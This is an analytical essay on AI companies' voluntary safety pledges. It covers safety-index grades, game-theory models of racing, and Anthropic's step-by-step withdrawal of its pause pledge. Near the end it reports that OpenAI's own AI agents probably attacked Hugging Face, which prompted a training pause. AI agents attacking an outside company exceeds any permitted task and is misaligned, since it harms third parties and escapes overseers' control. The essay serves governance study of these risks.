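The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. For the summer edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The panel considered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and existential safety, which means a company's readiness for the most extreme risks, including loss of control over advanced AI.

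The panellists used American school grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and some did not grade every area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area scores.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
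| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Grades fell for four of the eight companies that had an earlier grade, and rose only for Meta. The panel criticised several companies for weakening their pledges to pause. Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, which is worth 2.3 points, by 0.02, and the institute lists its grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text. The winter and summer editions also differ in method. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on serious safety incidents and military use, and the panel's membership changed slightly, with Trager joining. These changes could explain some of the decline.

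The institute isn't neutral. It published the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause, and it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company has endorsed the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did. Because the panellists chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, readers can't work out how much these two indicators mattered. Using independent graders limits the institute's influence over the results, but its staff chose the questions and assembled the evidence.

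The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading. Its low grades for them therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmation of what Stelling and colleagues found.

The Future of Life Institute treated companies' silence in the opposite way to Wang and colleagues. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it, and looked instead at how they assess the cyber risks of their models. This avoids penalizing a company for reasonable secrecy, but it also means that a company with poor security loses nothing by hiding it.

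The audits agree fairly well on which companies are ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the first three places in both the White House audit and the index, though in a different order. All three publish a lot, which may partly explain the agreement.

### Why the scores don't show what the promises changed

None of these studies can show whether companies behaved differently because they had made a promise. All 16 companies in the White House audit had signed, so there are no non-signers to compare them with. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice from that spring could earn a point even though the first companies signed months later. Some points have obvious causes other than the promise. Every company reports what its models can do, as any seller would. Every company also got a point for joining a forum to share information,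 because all 16 belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up.

The companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The two months between them can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business, in which case the scores reflect differences between the companies more than any effect of signing. They recommend that companies report, six months after a pledge, what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have an incentive to give a flattering answer to the second question, but the report would at least record when they acted.

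Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, so their results don't show how companies behave with or without a promise. The Future of Life Institute graded some companies that never signed the Seoul text, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has a framework. But Mistral and Z.ai signed it and have no framework either. Four companies are too few to support a conclusion, and three of them are Chinese and work under rules that give them less reason to publish voluntary policies.

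The timing of the frameworks is better evidence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), published in September 2024, counted only four companies with a framework. By November 2025 there were at least 12, more than half of them announced that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Seven of the original Seoul signers had no framework in May 2024 but had one by March 2025, around a deadline they had publicly accepted. The deadline probably contributed to this change.

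Some of those companies would probably have written a framework later anyway, especially as laws in the European Union and California began to rely on such documents. The Seoul pledge most likely led them to publish one sooner, but a published framework can still be weak. Cohere's, which the company wrote after signing in Seoul, scored 8%. To show that the pledge also changed conduct, someone would have to find a model that a company held back or made safer because of its framework, and then establish that the company wouldn't have done the same without one.

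## How competition wears a promise down

A company that holds back a model to keep a promise can lose potential customers to a rival. Two companies may be better off if both keep the promise, but each may still gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show when that gain is large enough to end the promise.

### A promise between two firms

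Suppose two firms have promised to test each new model fully before release. In every period, each firm either keeps the promise or breaks it by cutting the tests short. If both keep it, each earns R. If both break it, each earns P, which is less than R because neither gets ahead and both sell less reliable products. If only one breaks it, that firm earns T, the highest payoff, because it reaches customers first, and the other earns the least. Economists call a game with this ranking of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms played it only once, each would do better by breaking the promise, whatever the other did.

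Firms that compete for years can punish each other for breaking a promise. Suppose each of two firms keeps the promise until it learns that the other has broken it, then breaks it too from that point on. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to the next period relative to this one. With a δ of 0.9, a firm values $100 in the next period as much as $90 now.

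If both firms keep the promise for good, each one's earnings are worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Now suppose one firm breaks the promise and the other takes k periods to notice. The cheat earns T in each of those k periods. After that, both firms break the promise and the cheat earns P for good. Its earnings are worth

T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k P / (1 − δ).

Keeping the promise pays only if R / (1 − δ) is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to

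δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

On the right side, T − R is what the cheat gains each period before the rival finds out, and T − P is how much its earnings fall afterward.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. With δ = 0.9, the promise survives a delay of six periods (0.9^6 is about 0.53) but not seven (0.9^7 is about 0.48).

Suppose there is also a 20% chance each period that the race ends, leaving nothing further at stake. Each firm then has an 80% chance of reaching the next period, so δ falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The promise now survives a delay of only two periods, since 0.72² is about 0.52 and 0.72³ is about 0.37. The table gives the total value of each course.

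| | Keep for good | Break, noticed after 2 periods | After 3 | After 6 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 30.0 | 17.6 | 20.8 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| δ = 0.72 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 16.4 |

The promise can still fail even if the condition holds. If each firm expects the other to break it from the start, each does best by breaking it too, however patient they are.

### Detection, rivalry and a decisive lead

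The market determines most of the quantities in this condition, but the delay k depends largely on what the firms let others see, for instance by admitting outside evaluators. The delay can be long: OpenAI's shortfall on its compute pledge took ten months to become public, and did so only because insiders talked.

Stronger competition raises T, since a firm that gets ahead takes more of the market. If T rises from 5 to 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and, with δ = 0.9, the promise survives a delay of only two periods. The promise can survive longer delays if an open race would be worse for both firms, because they have more to lose. If P were −3 instead of 1, with T still at 5, it would survive a delay of thirteen periods.

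This assumes that the rival can catch up once it notices, so that the cheat's payoff falls back to P. In AI, the rival may not catch up, particularly if a company can use its newest model to build the next one faster. Suppose the cheat's lead is worth 2 a period after discovery. The promise then survives a delay of three periods. If the lead is worth 3, as much as mutual restraint, the cheat goes unpunished and the promise fails even if the rival notices after a single period. A pledge between close competitors is therefore most fragile when each believes the next model could decide the race.

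### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which teams make no promises and compete only once. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, and at the maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

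The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know about capabilities | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, though Armstrong and colleagues found that the effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. More surprisingly, knowing about rivals' capabilities also adds danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, although one that knows it is well ahead can be careful.

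Openness and leads mean different things here than in the repeated game, where openness helps and a big lead does harm. In that game, openness lets a firm see whether a rival keeps its word, whereas these teams have made no promises and learn only how strong their rivals are. A firm that already has a lead can keep a promise more easily, but the chance to win a lead by cheating is a reason to cheat. In practice, a company that opens its laboratory to show that it is going slowly may also reveal how close it is to the front.

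*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms would keep pace with safety research ("pacing") without a government to make them.

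Whether pacing lasts depends on how high the risk is. When the risk is low, pacing collapses however quickly the firms can observe each other. When it is high enough, pacing can last even if they observe each other slowly. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and pacing survives only if firms can detect a rival's hidden progress within a certain time. If the risk beyond the safety threshold is constant, that time limit comes from a condition of the same form as the inequality above. Faster safety research and greater patience also favour pacing.

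One of their examples shows why a firm in this middle range can't just choose the better outcome. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes once the rival has caught up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it never slows. The difference is only about 1.5% and depends on invented numbers, but it is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

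Trust matters as well as detection. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can stop for good but can't be sure their rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster, whatever their preferences. At middling trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Still faster detection restores the chance of an early stop. A modest improvement in transparency may therefore disappoint the companies that agree to it.

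In both models, firms can punish a broken promise only by racing. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a penalty. They simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns the most. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in an accident. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an institution can slow it down. Developers who made no agreement are not punished.

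If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the results fall into three ranges:

- When the risk of an accident is below 33%, the developers as a group earn more by taking it, and most of them decline to sign.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would earn more by working safely, but each developer is drawn to unsafe work. Developers who sign and punish violators spread through the lower part of this range.
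- Above 78%, safe work pays without any agreement.

Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary pledges can do better than punishing all unsafe work, which would also suppress risks worth taking. But the penalty for breaking a pledge has to hurt the violator much more than the developer who imposes it. When it slows both equally, some developers sign the pledge and then break it.

This is encouraging for voluntary pledges in principle, but it involves a kind of pledge that AI companies have hardly tried. The signers of the White House and Seoul commitments have no agreed way to slow down a signer that cheats. The simulated developers can also see a violation immediately. The low-risk result is based only on what developers earn, so it doesn't show that people outside the industry would want them to take those risks.

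A laboratory experiment suggests that people react to rivals much as the repeated game assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a race where a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

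Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' taste for risk made a detectable difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. In the main analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, although this pattern was statistically weaker. The researchers found both patterns only after the hypotheses they had registered in advance had failed, so a new experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them. The participants were also volunteers playing for small stakes, which is very different from making decisions on a company's board.

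### What a game between two firms leaves out

A single breach can end the arrangement for everyone, and a breach is more likely when more firms take part. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of breaking its promise in any period, the chance of getting through that period without a breach is about 90% with two firms and 60% with ten. Punishment also becomes harder to target, because a firm that resumes racing to punish one cheat also hurts the rivals that kept their word.

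Dividing an industry among more firms can be dangerous even when the firms have made no promises. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of disaster when a firm reaches AGI. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI is, on average, bad for them. Mergers and devices that bind firms to their word can improve outcomes in some of the cases studied.

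Some firms near the front, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, may also stay outside an agreement. In Han and colleagues' simulation, the developers who sign protect themselves by working unsafely whenever they face a developer who hasn't. OpenAI's competitor clause is a milder version of this protection. Under such a clause, one careless outsider can release every signer from its promise. Signers can reduce that risk by limiting the clause to rivals that are close to overtaking them.

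Companies also depend on people who never made the promise. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical article by Gallagher from The Midas Project, cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power won't pay for huge training runs if a safety promise cuts into returns, so even a company that cares about safety has to behave like one that maximises profit. In the two-firm game, impatient investors lower δ. If δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the promise in the worked example survives a delay of three periods instead of six. An investor that expects to own its shares for decades, or that fears a disaster would ruin the whole industry, could have the opposite effect.

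The game treats each firm as a single player with fixed aims, but companies change their leaders. A new chief executive may care less about a predecessor's promise, so rivals have to guess whether the company will keep it. Even if the new leader intends to keep it, rivals who expect it to end soon have less reason to keep their own promises.

Customers can counter all these pressures by paying more for safe products. Suppose customers' trust adds 1 to a firm's earnings each period for as long as they believe it keeps its promise. With δ = 0.9, the promise then survives a delay of up to eight periods instead of six. The improvement is modest because a firm that cheats keeps its customers' trust until they find out. With δ = 0.72, the longest delay the promise survives is still two periods.

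Rewards work better if a firm has to prove its product is safe before selling it. Han and colleagues compare AI with vaccines. A vaccine maker earns nothing from beating its rivals until regulators approve its product, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model and start earning at once.

### "If we don't build it, they will"

Many people use this logic to argue against restraint in general. They say that if one company slows down, a rival will build the same system a little later, perhaps with less care, and the company will have lost its influence for nothing. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. People make the same argument about countries. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed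 "fanciful" to him.

The essay, by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes that AI companies and countries are trapped in such a game. Readers can enter their own estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which changes the payoffs. Suppose a firm that races alone earns its payoff of 5 only if the hurried system works, and nothing if it fails. At a 40% chance of failure, racing alone earns 3 on average, the same as mutual restraint. If failure is more likely than that, a firm has no reason to race against a rival that holds back.

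A company that would hold back if its rivals did may still have a reason to race against one that doesn't, since the rival's system could cause a disaster anyway. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but is better off acting alone if it expects the other to desert. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. In a stag hunt, the belief that "they will build it anyway" can be self-fulfilling, because each company races when it expects the others to, and by racing it confirms their expectation that it will.

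Critics also suspect that the argument is an excuse. A company that wants to race for money or prestige has good reason to say that its rivals leave it no choice, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sincere. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei said he would prefer that too, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Such statements commit a company to little as long as nobody expects its rivals to agree.

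Defenders of racing can reply that a company can't choose the terms on which it competes. Even if every firm would prefer to slow down together, one that slows alone can lose, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Amodei added at the same event that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A joint promise to slow down may also raise antitrust problems. And if a rival government considers AI decisive for its security, it is unlikely to change course because one company set a good example.

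The reply is convincing about an open-ended pause by one company, but much less so about restraint in general. Most safety promises are far less of a burden than a pause, and a company with a comfortable lead can keep them and stay ahead. The argument is also weakest for the company leaders who warn most loudly about disaster. On Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, mutual restraint could hold if these leaders believe the danger is high and would hit their own companies too, and if each company could see soon enough what the others were doing. Such a company can show it is sincere by paying for ways to check its rivals' conduct and letting them check its own. It can start doing this before anyone else has agreed to slow down.

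## How AI companies rewrote their promises to pause

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions on a public page with notes on each change, so readers can follow its pause pledge from the first wording to the withdrawal in February 2026.

### The pledge of 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on US rules for handling dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs that it could copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to secure such a model well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal its weights.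 It also promised not to release the model until expert testers had tried hard to get dangerous help from it and failed.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to protect them. It also promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months, and each time a model's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. A model that passed one test should therefore not have become dangerous before the next, which would come after at most a fourfold increase.

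If a model triggered a warning test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It could resume if it put the safeguards in place, or if it showed that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If the model had already reached the next level, staff had to lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

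The company allowed itself one narrow exception: in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen its rules substantially if AI could help in the defence. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would explain itself publicly as far as possible. A competitor's mediocre safeguards would not count as an emergency. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it would not include other companies' models in the baseline when it measured how much danger its own model added, because including them could start a race to the bottom.

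### How the exception widened

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024. It opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opens with the same sentence.

But in a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic had made the exception much broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compares the two clauses. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The other developer no longer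 had to be a rogue state, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and in one area hadn't designed its tests to give the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Few companies publish such a list, and doing so makes Anthropic's other claims of compliance somewhat easier to believe. But Anthropic responded to two of the lapses by relaxing the rules, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

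In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped in levels. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the company made it just before it first put ASL-3 protections into effect that month.

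| Version | In force from | Main change that bears on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards lag, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Pause pledge kept, with a much broader exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard |
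| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause pledge dropped, Risk Reports and a safety roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research |

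### What version 3.0 dropped and what it kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its unilateral promises include the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons that were already running:

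- classifiers, which are AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed
- access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from the classifiers
- red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and threat intelligence, to find out whether users can get round the safeguards
- the existing security controls.

Anthropic may change the details, but it promised protection at least as strong. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

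Anthropic's promises about future models changed most. It had promised to protect model weights against theft by states, and to make a full argument for safety once a model could do the work of a junior researcher. Both promises became recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic moved the threshold for the safety argument to a much more capable model. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations from its policy, without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had promised to keep assessing them.

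Williams and Freund describe how version 3.0 reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will hold back until it can match them. It doesn't have to delay in a close race if even one rival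 is careless. In the repeated game between two firms, a promise is most likely to fail under those same conditions, so the remaining pledge applies mainly when it would be easiest to keep.

Anthropic promised two kinds of document in place of the pledge. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all the models it has released and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must both approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of these goals, but one was only to launch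 some security research projects and the other was to write an internal report.

Outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. It has since strengthened the review rules, and the trustees can now ask for a review at any time.

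Other revisions made the remaining duties less likely to apply. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause. The threshold isn't met if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it equally. Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI begins to speed up its own improvement dramatically, but the promises to delay and the mandatory outside review don't apply until then.

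### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons that it said reinforced one another.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

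Politics had also moved against regulation, and the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, Anthropic said it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited as an example the research institute RAND, which considers SL5, its top standard for protecting model weights, "currently not possible". The example is weaker than it looks, because the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was SL4, one level lower.

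Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. He thinks the old policy was doing harm, and he doesn't present the change as a reluctant concession to competitors.

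Karnofsky's main argument is that the pledge put pressure on the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready for attacks by states in that time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, they would therefore be calling for a halt that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

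This is persuasive evidence of a flaw because it comes from someone who worked inside the process. But the pressure arose because the company that would be hurt by a pause also decided whether one was due. Anthropic relieved that pressure by removing the requirement to pause. It could also have given the decision to outside reviewers, although Karnofsky says suitable ones are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could become major donors to its non-profits.

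Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block dangerous requests largely because the policy required robust protection. Many teams with other priorities also had to cooperate by running the classifiers in Anthropic's products, dealing with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and deciding on exemptions. This is an insider's opinion, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, his account is more specific than most claims that a pledge changed conduct. He attributes the effect to staff knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it.

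He concludes that a promise works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that runners do better chasing a personal record than a world record. Stopping state-backed thieves was so far out of reach that staff didn't know where to begin, and they lost the urgency that had driven them to reach ASL-3.

Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the present political climate and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever it signalled. He doesn't rule out a pause under other circumstances, but he isn't confident that anyone can specify them in advance.

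### The charge of a broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. A person who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause pledge, for instance, can't undo the years spent there. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the weakened commitments and was more troubled by what he saw as Anthropic's refusal to take responsibility for the lack of regulation.

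Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He is frustrated that people treated a first draft as sacred. But he accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding pledge to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

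The 2023 text doesn't fully support his account. The only exception Anthropic described then was the extreme emergency, and it said expressly that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. It called its ASL-3 commitments "difficult, binding constraints" and expected most revisions to be incremental, whereas it describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic added the warning about ordinary competitors a year later, in version 2.0. People who joined or praised the company before then had little reason to think that one careless rival would free it from its commitments.

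Anthropic did not use its exception either. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it used its general power to amend the policy. Karnofsky considered waiting until the exception applied, but he thought this would teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone. Critics can answer that companies learn much the same lesson when one of them withdraws a promise before it becomes inconvenient.

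Anthropic withdrew the pledge without ever declaring that a pause was due, so it is hard to say that it broke the pledge in the strict sense, and nobody found out whether it would have paused. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0, which removed that threshold, took effect two weeks later.

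Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They were also less worried than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

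Williams and Freund still see losses in the change. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas Anthropic will attract much less attention if it admits a high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding transparency in return. Anthropic will also largely be assessing its own work. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

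Those suggestions show that Anthropic had more than three options. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against an open-ended pause that might last years and end only when a company meets a standard nobody knows how to meet. It is much weaker against short, fixed delays or a promise to give a year's notice before withdrawing a pledge. That notice would have given employees and others who relied on the pledge time to respond.

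### Competitor clauses at other companies

By 2026 the other large developers had also tied their safeguards to what their rivals do, though in different ways.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most carefully limited. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has released and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and announce the change publicly, so outsiders would know it had used the clause. However, OpenAI itself decides whether most of these conditions are met.

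Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and gives the company more freedom. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It didn't say how many others, or promise to announce a decision not to adopt them. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but it listed what it would do regardless of what other companies did.

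Meta's promise to pause depends partly on what its competitors have released. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model is no longer unique and the duty to stop may never arise. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in its 2023 footnote. Meta would not need to amend its policy or invoke an exception, so the public might never notice that a competitor's release had lowered Meta's standards.

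In July 2026 the panel for the AI Safety Index criticised several companies for weakening their pledges to pause. Clauses in the pledges let a company change its commitment in response to a rival's conduct, so each pledge depends on the least careful of the leading companies. None of the companies has given an outsider the power to decide whether a rival's conduct justifies a change.

### What made companies stop in 2026

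Karnofsky defended version 3.0 in February, writing that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some of their work.

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

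OpenAI's April 2025 framework came close to requiring this. In it, the company promised to halt further development of any model at its "Critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). But that is weaker than finding that Astra had reached it, and the attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to stop. The framework may have added to the pressure without being decisive.

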